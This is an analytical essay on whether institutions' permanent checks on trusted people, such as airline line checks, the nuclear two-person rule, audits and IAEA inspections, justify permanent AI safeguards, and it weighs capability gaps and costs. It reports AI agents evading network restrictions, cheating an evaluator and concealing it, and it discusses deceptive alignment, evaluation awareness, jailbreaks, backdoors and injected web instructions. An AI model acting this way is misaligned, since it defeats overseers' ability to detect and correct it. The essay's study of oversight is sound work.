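# Do permanent checks on trusted people show that AI safeguards should be permanent?

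## The argument from trusted people to AI, and the main objection

Institutions often go on checking people long after judging them trustworthy. For example, a captain with thirty years' service at a US airline still may not fly an airliner without a second pilot. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the captain must also have passed a line check (an observed flight on a typical route) and a proficiency check (a test of set manoeuvres) within the past year. Within the past six months, the captain must have either passed another proficiency check or completed an approved simulator course. A captain who fails a check may not fly for the airline until he passes. The rules are stricter for captains than for co-pilots, who have no yearly line check and may take simulator training instead of the proficiency check.

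EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, studied whether airliners could safely fly with one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two with present cockpits. This result does not show that one pilot is dangerous, but it leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to remove the second pilot. EASA accepts that one pilot might be shown to be as safe as two in a future cockpit that can monitor the pilot's alertness.

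Some writers on artificial intelligence treat such checks as a model for AI safeguards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty, including auditors, the co-pilot's right to object and the bank rule that whoever enters a payment cannot approve it. One could easily conclude from such examples that developers should keep AI systems under outside control permanently, however well the systems behave. The usual reply is that checks on people work only because the people being checked are not far more capable than those checking them.

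### Checks, safeguards and dispositions

A *check* is an arrangement by which someone else can detect, block or reverse what a person, institution or AI system does. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that writers on AI often confuse oversight with control, and they use "control" only for what happens before or during an act. "Check" is broader and covers both a lock on a safe and an audit of last year's accounts. The person, institution or AI system that carries out a check is the *overseer*. The *detection probability* is the chance that the check catches a harmful act in time to stop it or punish it. Some checks depend little on detection. A *two-person rule*, for example, requires two authorised people to take part in an act, so that neither can do it alone. Two missile keys placed too far apart for one officer to turn both enforce such a rule.

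A *safeguard* is a check on an AI system that lies outside the model, such as monitoring, limited permissions, required approval or shutdown. A model's *disposition* is what it is inclined to do of its own accord, whether or not anything would stop it from doing otherwise. The two can produce identical behaviour. If a model never reads the payroll file, it may have no inclination to, or it may lack the password. Developers see the behaviour and have to infer the disposition, and the inference gets harder with *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is under test, which may change how it behaves. (Captains have something similar. They know when the check pilot is on board.)

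A safeguard is *load-bearing* if removing it would noticeably raise the risk. It can stop being load-bearing because the model's disposition has become so good that the safeguard has nothing left to stop, or because the model has become so capable that the safeguard would no longer stop it. In both cases the monitoring logs contain no incidents, which is a large part of why a long clean record is hard to interpret.

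Developers seldom plan to rely on one safeguard. An essay on the alignment blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes many "largely-independent lines of defense" to catch a model that turns out to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Engineers call this approach *defence in depth*, which means arranging several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause a disaster. The protection depends largely on the layers being independent, because five layers that the same fault can defeat may protect no better than one. A fault that defeats several layers at once is called a *common-cause failure*.

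### The argument in premises

The argument from trusted people to AI runs as follows.

1. Institutions keep people under checks even after judging them trustworthy.
2. The reasons for these checks do not lapse when a person earns trust.
3. The same reasons apply to AI systems.
4. Therefore developers should keep safeguards on AI systems in place, however well a model behaves.

The record only partly supports the first premise. Even the airline rules include some restrictions that end with experience. A co-pilot must normally leave take-offs and landings in difficult conditions to the captain until they have flown 100 hours on that type of aircraft. A developer who wants to relax safeguards on a well-behaved model could cite that rule as legitimately as others cite the line check. So the argument needs a reason to think that AI safeguards are like permanent checks rather than probationary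 ones.

That account has to come from the second premise. The reasons for it include that a judgment of trust may be mistaken, that people change, and that honest people make errors. If these are the reasons, a good record weakens them but does not remove them. The airline rules fit this reading fairly well, because a check pilot may waive some of the set manoeuvres for a currently qualified pilot but cannot waive the check itself.

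The third premise seems to me-too easily granted in most uses of the analogy.

EASA names five areas of concern about a lone pilot: incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), physiological needs, and cross-checks. The first four concern the human body and have no direct counterpart in a model. Only cross-checking, in which one pilot catches the other's mistakes, applies directly to AI. A defender of the argument can answer that models have failings of their own, and that one faulty model may run in thousands of copies at once. That may well be right, but it is a reason about AI that doesn't depend on the aviation example, and it would be just as good if airliners had only ever had one pilot. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede the general point. They call their fifty examples illustrative and deny that these are evidence that arrangements from other sectors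 transfer directly to AI. Three of these researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so the concession goes against their interest.

The argument still supports a presumption like the one EASA applied to the second pilot, that whoever wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that removing it is safe.

### The objection from the capability gap

Pilots are tested by other pilots. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes check pilots as airmen with the knowledge, training, experience and demonstrated ability to evaluate the skills of others. The co-pilot must also hold an airline transport certificate and a rating for the aircraft. The cockpit therefore has almost no *capability gap*, which is how far the checked party exceeds its overseer in the abilities that matter to the check. According to the objection, the check works because this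 gap is so small, and an AI system far more capable than its overseers would not meet that condition.

Rost (2026) states the objection in general form in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, arguing that theories of governance have always assumed roughly comparable cognitive ability in those who govern and those they govern. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators with staff economists can still tell whether the bank has met its inflation target. They can also read its minutes, question its officials and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may hold. Rost expects a radical cognitive gap to produce a common-cause failure, in which all the checks weaken together because each depends on the overseer's ability to judge performance.

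This argument has two limits. First, Rost has in mind a superintelligent system that holds public authority, which is very different from a model that writes software inside a company's network. Second, Rost counts a gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the checks, so the checks fail beyond that point almost by definition. Where that point lies is an open question, and it probably differs from check to check. For example, an overseer has to understand a proof to review it but can withhold a password without that kind of understanding, although deciding when to withhold it may take a good deal.

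The gap already matters in practice. In July 2026 the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reported a UN panel's finding that AI reasons at expert level in mathematics and science, and that the complexity of the tasks it can handle doubles every four to seven months. Computer security is more directly relevant, since many safeguards are security measures. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. But the agents did not outmatch people everywhere. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, although they understood what it meant only after an audit in July. The gap an overseer faces in December 2026 may therefore be wide for some checks and absent for others.

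### Three conclusions that need separating

People who draw on the analogy tend to run together three claims:

1. Developers should keep safeguards in place.
2. Safeguards will go on working as models become more capable.
3. Safety can rest on safeguards alone, whatever the model's disposition.

The argument in premises supports only the first claim. The airline rules don't show that a co-pilot will always stop a captain's error. Before the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest aviation accident, one of the captain's juniors had doubts but did not press them, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. Airlines also don't hire reckless captains and rely on co-pilots to restrain them. A captain needs a certificate and 1,000 hours of qualifying experience before the yearly checks begin.

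A made-up example shows how the capability gap affects the three claims differently. Suppose a model makes 100 disastrous attempts and a monitor catches 90 of them. A more capable model then makes the same 100 attempts, and the monitor catches only 10. The second claim has failed, and the third has failed badly, since anyone who relied on the monitor alone now suffers 90 disasters instead of 10. But the monitor still prevents 10 disasters, so it is worth keeping if it costs less than they would.

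Let *p* be the probability that the model attempts the harmful act, *d* the detection probability, *L* the loss if the act succeeds and *c* the cost of the safeguard. Assume that detection always prevents the loss. The safeguard is worth keeping when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. The remaining risk is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Someone who relies on safeguards alone has no assurance that *p* is small, so they need (1 − *d*) × *L* to be tolerable by itself. If *L* is a catastrophe, *d* must be very close to one, but a widening capability gap pushes *d* down.

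The objection can still undermine the first claim in two ways. If *d* falls to nearly zero, the safeguard has drawbacks and almost no benefit. The safeguard may also create false confidence and lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Both are real possibilities, but the objector has to show that one of them applies to a particular safeguard, and a capability gap alone does not establish either.

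The gap is also a reason to keep safeguards. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, who thinks good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about systems that are far more capable and work more independently. Jan Leike, a more optimistic alignment researcher, concedes in the same article that alignment work is still on "easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. If they are right, growing capability weakens the case for trusting a model's disposition at the same time as it weakens the safeguards.

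The most authoritative recent source on the second claim, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not settle it. It summarises the UN-established panel's study of the OpenAI incident, in which the agents also breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance of control over more capable systems, and it left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. It did not predict a severe loss of control. It also found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which makes the incident weaker evidence of a gap that no overseer could bridge. People plan around checks too, as embezzlers do when they learn when the auditors come. For the objection to hold, AI systems must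 be so much better at this than people that they find ways past checks faster than overseers can repair them.

Few people defend the third claim outright. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* comes nearest. It argues that nobody needs to guarantee that a superintelligent AI entity will behave well, because nobody needs to build superintelligence as a single entity. But that is a proposal to avoid creating the dangerous party, not to hold one in check. The same essay quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control. Anthropic's layered defences also have a narrower purpose. The essay proposes them for early systems of roughly human-level general ability, so that developers who discover a misaligned model can still correct course.

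## What happens to checks once a person or institution is trusted

Institutions' own rules are the obvious test of the first premise, that checks continue after a person or institution is trusted. The American rules on nuclear weapons are a good place to begin because they specify in unusual detail what changes once a person is judged trustworthy and what stays the same.

### People who handle nuclear weapons

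The US Air Force's two-person rule, which it calls the two-person concept, is meant to minimise a lone person's opportunities to do something wrong to a nuclear weapon and to detect any such act, according to the *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). The Air Force marks the areas around weapons and their critical components as "no-lone zones". Once work begins, at least two qualified people must stay with the weapon until they have secured it or other authorised people have relieved them. If one of them starts a wrong procedure, the other must stop it at once and report it.

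The Air Force requires each member of the team to have a reliability certificate, to have finished the training, to be assigned to the task, and to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The guards at the entrance cannot serve as the second person for somebody inside. These conditions lend some support to the objection from the capability gap, since the Air Force evidently thinks that a colleague who cannot follow the work cannot check it.

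A violation occurs when a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not he touched anything and however good his record is. Few exceptions are permitted. An immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security suspends the rule, but a war exercise does not. During some maintenance at missile sites, one person may watch a door alone, but only after the critical components have been removed and two combination locks secure the entrance. Nobody may know both combinations, so opening the locks still takes two people.

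The instruction distinguishes between degrees of trust in one place. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and neither may fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. This implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone, which is the closest the instruction comes to accepting trust in place of a second person. It probably allows this because the aircraft has only one seat. The 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction that this one replaced had the same requirements for team members.

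The U.S. Air Force keeps checking people after it certifies them as reliable enough for nuclear duty. Under its *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the official who certifies them, normally the unit's commander, must continue to observe their behaviour frequently. Certified military personnel take a drug test every calendar year. They must tell medical staff about their nuclear status before any treatment, and the staff must alert the official to anything that might impair judgment, such as a sedating drug. Certified personnel must also report their own problems and those of their colleagues, and failing to do so puts their own reliability in doubt.

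When someone has spent more than 60 days where nobody could evaluate him, such as on deployment, staff screen his records for the whole absence and the certifying official interviews him before he returns to nuclear duty. He does not need a new certificate, so his earlier good standing saves some work. An official who has doubts about someone can suspend him from nuclear duty without starting to revoke his certificate, and revocation is neither a punishment nor grounds for one. This presumably makes people more willing to report a colleague who is drinking too much or not sleeping.

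The programme also checks some of the officials who administer it. A higher-ranking reviewing official must certify the certifying official, and one person cannot hold both roles for the same unit. A commander above the level of a wing (roughly, a large base) may judge other people's reliability without being certified himself, unless he holds a designated nuclear post.

### Bankers and auditors

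Banks use a similar but cheaper alternative to the two-person rule, called *segregation of duties*. One employee enters a payment, another approves it, and a third compares the ledger with the bank statement. Anyone who wants to steal then needs either an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Barings made an exception for Nick Leeson, a star trader in Singapore, who also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. The losses he hid there caused the bank to collapse in 1995.

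Compulsory leave helps expose frauds that need daily attention. An employee who hides a loss by moving it from one account to another has to keep moving it, and cannot do so while away if someone else has taken over the work. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to require staff in sensitive posts to take at least two consecutive weeks away each year, with colleagues doing their daily work. This is supervisory guidance, not a statute. It applies to a manager of thirty years' standing as much as to a recent hire, and arguably matters more for the manager, who knows better how to hide a fraud.

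Checks of this kind can begin without suspicion. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks, and that statute made it binding only later.

Outside audits check the people at the top of a company. Managers prepare the accounts. Independent accountants then test a sample of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Companies listed on US exchanges go through this every year, even after a long run of clean opinions.

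Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in December 2001, had received a series of clean audit opinions even though it had hidden large debts in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended on Enron for fees. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for the company.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, much of which concerns the oversight of auditors. It created a public board that inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It barred auditors from selling bookkeeping and several other services to the companies they audit, and it made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. Under this rule, a long and comfortable working relationship is a reason to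 replace the overseer, even though it is usually a reason to trust someone.

The act also requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally. Management must assess the company's internal controls every year, and an outside auditor must report on them. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's report on controls, mainly because of the cost. The exemption depends on a company's size, so a large company does not qualify however honest it has been.

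### Pilots and the locked door

Airlines protect a flight with several layers. Doctors certify the pilots' health. Check pilots test their skill, usually in a simulator, where they can fail an engine just after take-off and watch how the crew copes. A second pilot watches the first, and since the attacks of September 2001 a reinforced door has kept passengers out of the cockpit. (A fault in the aircraft's design can get past all of these, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.)

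On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Nothing was wrong with his flying, so a test of skill would not have found the problem, and medical checks had not stopped him from flying. The captain was the remaining safeguard, but he was locked out by a door meant to keep out hijackers. Safeguards that look independent can interfere with each other in this way. OPSGROUP's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, written for people who plan and fly international flights, comments that the crash made the downside of very secure doors obvious.

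Three days later the European regulator, EASA, issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It advised airlines to reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit, and then either keep two authorised persons there at all times or adopt measures that addressed the risk equally well. The advice was temporary and never binding. That July, a task force recommended that EASA keep it and evaluate its benefits.

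The evaluation was largely negative. EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016) describes 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. Because pilots so outnumbered everyone else, EASA also analysed a weighted set of 268 answers from every airline, authority and trade association that had replied and a sample of the individuals. In that set, 81 found the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security, while others mentioned distraction in the cockpit and extra work for cabin crew. Many preferred better medical and psychological screening.

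This is weak evidence that the measure did not work. EASA warned that the results might not represent the industry, and opinions are a poor substitute for data on very rare accidents. Many respondents were also people subject to the check, or their unions. EASA nonetheless revised its advice in July 2016 to let each airline weigh the risks and decide for itself. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australia's regulator did the same.

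The softer advice lasted almost ten years, until 18 May 2026, when EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended two authorised persons in the cockpit at all times. The main reason is now the risk that a pilot falls ill while alone. EASA lists a 2024 Lufthansa flight among the incidents with one person in the cockpit, and notes that an aircraft can fly unmonitored for a long time if a lone pilot is incapacitated. It also cites experience from the United States, China and Japan, where having two people in the cockpit is mandatory, and from European airlines that had adopted the practice voluntarily. It concludes that any risks the practice has created do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit, but it publishes no figures. The advice is still not binding. A national authority may exempt an airline that documents an equivalent level of safety, the same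 burden of proof that EASA applied to flying with one pilot.

EASA softened the advice and later restored it, but neither change was a response to pilots gaining or losing trust. In the document that restored the recommendation, EASA described both incapacitation and deliberate acts as very unlikely.

The second person need not be able to fly. A member of the cabin crew with more than a year's experience qualifies, but isn't allowed to sit in a pilot's seat. Their job is to work the door, keep distractions away from the pilot and call for help if something goes wrong. The check can work despite the wide gap in flying skill, because opening a door for the captain takes no judgment about how to fly. The same check would be useless for catching a subtle error in the approach. The Air Force requires a colleague who can recognise a wrong procedure, but not every check needs one.

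### States under nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections, which it calls "safeguards", are the clearest example of a check that becomes lighter as confidence in a state grows.

A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare that declaration with what they find on site. The inspection timetable depends mainly on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Under criteria that the IAEA (2014) describes, inspectors aim to detect the sudden loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material within a month if it is ready for weapons use, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it would need much more processing. The criteria also set the probability of detection for each task at 20%, 50% or 90%, with higher probabilities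 for material closer to weapons use.

Most states have also signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared activities. If this extra scrutiny satisfies the IAEA that all the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, it draws the *broader conclusion*. It can then move the state to *integrated safeguards*, which involve fewer routine visits, partly because the state has let inspectors see more. For example, the three-month goal for spent fuel at power reactors can become a yearly one.

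The IAEA's visits continue, and its stated policy is that checking nuclear accounts in the field will remain at the core of its work. It also has ways of getting more out of each visit. By 2014 it had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities, and 278 surveillance and radiation systems were sending data to its headquarters. A state that cannot predict the next inspection may gain little from having fewer inspections.

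The IAEA reports that 75 of the 137 states with both kinds of agreement had the broader conclusion in 2024. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, reports that 71 of those 75 were under integrated safeguards, so the lighter regime is the normal result of good standing. But good standing has to be renewed, and a state can lose it without doing anything wrong. Ukraine was under the lighter regime in 2014. Inspectors had found no sign of weapons work there, but in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside the country's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material.

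The IAEA also plans inspections without judging a state's intentions. Its analysts work through the technically plausible routes by which the state could acquire weapons material. In AI safety terms, they plan around capability rather than disposition. A friendly government with a large enrichment plant therefore gets more attention than an unfriendly one with no nuclear industry.

### Office-holders and the order to launch

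Constitutions apply the same approach to political office. James Madison and David Hume gave the classic reasons for designing offices as though a knave might hold them. A US president needs the Senate's consent to appoint judges and cabinet members, needs Congress to provide money, and can have orders struck down by the courts. These checks stay in place after a good first term. The Twenty-second Amendment goes further by barring anyone from winning a third presidential election, so it mainly affects people whom voters have already trusted twice. Federal judges, by contrast, normally keep their posts for life and nobody re-examines their fitness, although higher courts can still reverse their rulings.

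By contrast, the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without anyone's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. If warning systems indicate an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders, who describe the threat and the options. He can choose from prepared war plans in a briefcase that an aide keeps close by. He then identifies himself with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out.

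The codes verify who is giving the order, but not whether the order is sensible. Officers have to obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. The reliability programme covers Defense Department personnel and contractors, not the president. The president can therefore order the use of a warhead without the qualified colleague and yearly drug test required of a technician who works on it.

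The official reason for not requiring a second key-holder is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the technical steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Finding, briefing and persuading a second key-holder could use up all of that time.

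This is a serious argument when missiles are already on their way. It is much weaker for a first strike, which the president may also order alone, because there might be days to deliberate. Some members of Congress and outside analysts want the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and the bills before Congress include the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025. Critics of keeping the option of a prompt launch point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, and that having both fast and slow options strengthens deterrence. Nobody in the Congressional Research Service's account of the debate argues that presidents are too trustworthy to need a check.

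### Minot, where the checks existed on paper

Institutions may not carry out the checks they require. In late August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear weapons under its wing. PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) reports that the crew apparently did not know about the weapons, and that 36 hours passed before anyone accounted for them.

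According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four different groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried before the aircraft left, but the procedures were not followed. Staff at Minot had once used orange cones and several placards to set nuclear missiles apart from the others. By August 2007, the only marker was a sheet of paper on the pylon that held the missiles.

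If each group skipped its check one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all four would skip their checks together one time in a hundred million. It is far more likely that something had made all four careless at once, which would make Minot a common-cause failure. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked for the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations.

Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, notes that when the board reviewed progress three and a half years later, it recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units. This suggests that adding inspections can eventually stop helping, but it is not an argument against the two-person rule, which is a different kind of check.

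Rule books are good evidence that institutions still require checks on people they trust, but they don't show how often those people comply or how many thefts and accidents the checks prevent. For audits, at least, researchers have measured some of the effects directly.

### What trust changes

Once an institution trusts someone, it usually checks them less often and less closely. The IAEA visits less often, and the Air Force does not make a certified officer start again after a long deployment. But this works only for checks that can be reduced, such as inspections that can happen once a year instead of four times. A rule that two people must take part in an act can't be reduced this way, because the second person is either there or not. Institutions mostly keep such rules in force for everyone, perhaps because the only alternative is to abolish them.

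Institutions that drop a check or leave it out rarely give trust as the reason. Congress exempted small companies from an audit requirement because of its cost, and the president can order a nuclear launch without a second person's approval because getting it would take time. EASA softened its advice to keep two people in the cockpit after a survey in which most respondents doubted that this worked. A developer could similarly remove an AI safeguard because it is too slow for an agent that acts in milliseconds, or because it costs more than it is worth. Such reasons should be considered, but they don't depend on how well the model has behaved.

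Nuclear weapons, airliners and bank vaults are a biased sample, because a single failure can be ruinous and we would therefore expect the checks to last. Many checks in ordinary life end. A British driver who passes the test at 17 can drive for the rest of his life without taking another, although the police may still stop him. Even the airlines' limits on new co-pilots lapse with experience. So the first premise holds for work in which rare failures are very harmful, but it is doubtful for institutions in general. An AI system that drafts letters may be more like the driver than the missile crew.

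The IAEA's practice is probably the most useful precedent for a developer who wants to relax safeguards on a well-behaved model. The agency reduces its checks only after a period of closer scrutiny, and it withdraws its favourable conclusion when it no longer has enough evidence for it, even if it suspects no wrongdoing. A developer following this example would test a model less often only as long as the developer could still tell whether the model had changed.

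## Theoretical reasons for checking someone who is probably trustworthy

Many institutional checks continue after someone has been judged trustworthy, but the rules seldom include a reason. The best-known explanation is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and if angels governed, the government would need no controls. He regarded elections as the main control on rulers, but thought experience had taught people to add "auxiliary precautions". His chief precaution was to give officials in each branch of government both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. An ambitious senator who defends the Senate's powers then also protects the public, whether or not he means to.

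David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), had already endorsed a blunter maxim, that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave who cares only for his private interest. Otherwise people's liberty depends on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume thought was no security. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by saying that most individuals care about their honour, but a politician who does wrong for his party can count on its approval. And because an assembly decides by majority, it can act as if it had no honest members even when it has some.

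Hume's point about majorities applies fairly strongly to AI. Having a thousand copies of a model vote on a decision gives a developer little protection, because a flaw in one copy is probably present in most of them.

Both writers also recognized that the party being checked may be the stronger one. Hume thought the House of Commons could have taken over the whole British government because it controlled the money. He argued that it held back because the Crown had enough posts to offer individual members. Madison expected the legislature to dominate, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected in different ways. Both remedies divide the stronger party, which would be hard to do with copies of a model that all pursue the same goal.

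Madison and his allies wanted checks in addition to good character. According to *Federalist 57* (1788), a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. That supports keeping safeguards on a well-behaved model, but it doesn't support relying on safeguards alone.

Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, explain why it can be prudent to assume the worst. Rules written for knaves are unnecessary or somewhat inefficient if the rulers turn out to be angels, but the result is much worse if the rules were written for angels and the rulers turn out to be knaves. This is a good argument when the inefficiency is small, but it doesn't show that the inefficiency is small. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues against precautionary constitutional rules and favours weighing the risks on every side. Turley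 (2015), reviewing Vermeule's book, was unpersuaded. At least for AI safeguards, Vermeule seems right that someone has to weigh the drawbacks of precaution, and the rule given later in this report accounts for them.

### Reasons that survive a judgment of trust

Anyone who vets people will sometimes misjudge them. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants for a sensitive post would abuse it, and vetting rejects 90% of those applicants and nobody else. About 1 in 1,000 of the people who pass would still abuse the post. An institution that employs 1,000 of them should expect about one bad employee, and checks limit what that person can do.

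This reason also applies to AI, but copies of a model could all be bad at once. Suppose a developer has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong about a model and runs 1,000 copies of it. Almost certainly all the copies are sound, but there is a small chance that all of them are bad. The expected number of bad copies is still one, but the worst case is far worse. Under guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts group components, such as pumps, that share a manufacturer, mission or environment, for example, because a single cause could make them all fail. Copies of a model are more alike than any two pumps.

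A developer has some advantages over a personnel officer, such as being able to test the same model a million times. But the model may pass the tests by pretending. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system acts as if it shared its developers' goals until people can no longer stop it. They call the evidence for it tentative.

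People also change after they pass the vetting. They run into debt, start drinking or come to resent their employer, which is why the Air Force keeps observing people it has already certified. A model has no such private life, and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same until somebody retrains it. But retraining can change it a great deal. Dung and Mai describe an experiment in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code then misbehaved in a wide range of other areas, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. New tools, instructions or stored memories can alter a model's behaviour even without retraining. The possibility of change is therefore a reason to check models too, but a developer can keep a model nearly unchanged between checks, which an airline can't do with a captain. The developer might reasonably tie some checks to changes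 in the model or its setup instead of to the calendar.

Honest people make mistakes, and so do well-meaning models. This reason carries over most easily, because it doesn't depend on the model's disposition at all. It may also be the one that a capability gap affects least. A model that has misread an invoice isn't trying to hide the fact, and an overseer can often catch the error by comparing two totals, without being able to do the model's work. (The errors that remain in a very capable model's work may be harder to spot, of course.)

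Someone else may control or impersonate a trustworthy person. A criminal can threaten a bank manager's family, and a thief with a stolen password can log in as the employee who owns it. People can similarly manipulate an AI model through its input. Users write prompts called *jailbreaks*, which get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that a model reads while working for somebody else. Dung and Mai noted in 2025 that models were still susceptible to some jailbreaks despite massive efforts to prevent them. They also cited an experiment in which standard training methods failed to remove a *backdoor*, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

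Manipulation is probably a stronger reason for checking AI systems than for checking people. An attacker with access to a model can practice manipulating it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a bank manager, and a trick that works on one copy will usually work on the others. Better goals would only partly help, since an attacker can still deceive a model with good goals.

Third parties need assurance too. Passengers can't examine the captain's record before they board, and a hospital that buys an AI system can't see everything that made its developer confident in it. This reason largely carries over to AI, but it justifies only checks that outsiders can verify, because a secret monitor may prevent harm but can't reassure anyone outside the company. Visible checks can also help the trusted party. If money goes missing, a cashier whose manager counts the till every night can show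 that it wasn't taken from the till.

A long record of good conduct mostly resolves the worries that we have misjudged someone or that they will change. It does much less to address mistakes and manipulation, and outsiders may be unable to verify the record. The second premise of the argument from trusted people, that the reasons for checks remain after someone earns trust, is therefore fairly strong for AI, but it doesn't settle whether a particular check is worth having.

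### When a check is worth its cost

The simple comparison between a safeguard's benefit and its cost left out the harm that a check itself can do. The reinforced cockpit door on the Germanwings flight is an extreme example. More ordinary ones are an approval step that delays an urgent repair and a monitoring system that stores private data for an attacker to steal. Counting such harm, a check is worth keeping when

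*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *h*,

where *h* is that harm and, as before, *p* is the chance of a harmful act, *d* the detection probability, *L* the loss and *c* the cost.

If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a monitor would catch the attempt half the time, the monitor's expected benefit is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $500,000 a year. If the model becomes so capable that the monitor would catch only 1% of attempts, the benefit falls to $10,000 a year. A monitor whose expense and harm together come to $100,000 a year is worth running in the first case but not the second.

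Trust lowers *p* and a capability gap lowers *d*, so both reduce the benefit of a check, but trust improves safety and a capability gap worsens it. Suppose the monitor still catches half of all attempts, but excellent evidence about the model's disposition has reduced *p* to 1 in a million. The monitor's benefit is now only $5,000 a year, and the risk that remains with the monitor in place is also $5,000 a year. For the very capable model, the monitor's benefit is similarly small, at $10,000, but the remaining risk is $990,000. A developer could sensibly drop the monitor in both cases, but that would be a sign that things were going well only for the trusted model.

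If greater capability also weakens the case for trusting a model's disposition, the developer should raise its estimate of *p* as *d* falls. With *d* at 1%, a rise in *p* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 would restore the monitor's full benefit of $500,000.

The hardest number to obtain is *p*. After *n* independent trials without an incident, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing from a clean record alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 years of operation. Running 30,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies are not independent trials. If they all share a flaw that only a rare input triggers, and that input does not turn up during the year, the record will be clean despite the flaw. So a developer who claims a very low *p* needs other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model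 works.

### Deterrence and the inspection game

Checks on people discourage violations as well as catching them. Game theorists study this deterrent effect with the *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check.

Suppose that a violation gains the violator *g* if nobody detects it and costs a penalty *F* if somebody does. The overseer inspects a fraction *q* of cases, and each inspection catches a violation with probability *d*. The violator then pays the penalty with probability *qd* and keeps the gain otherwise, so that the expected value of breaking the rule is

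(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *F*.

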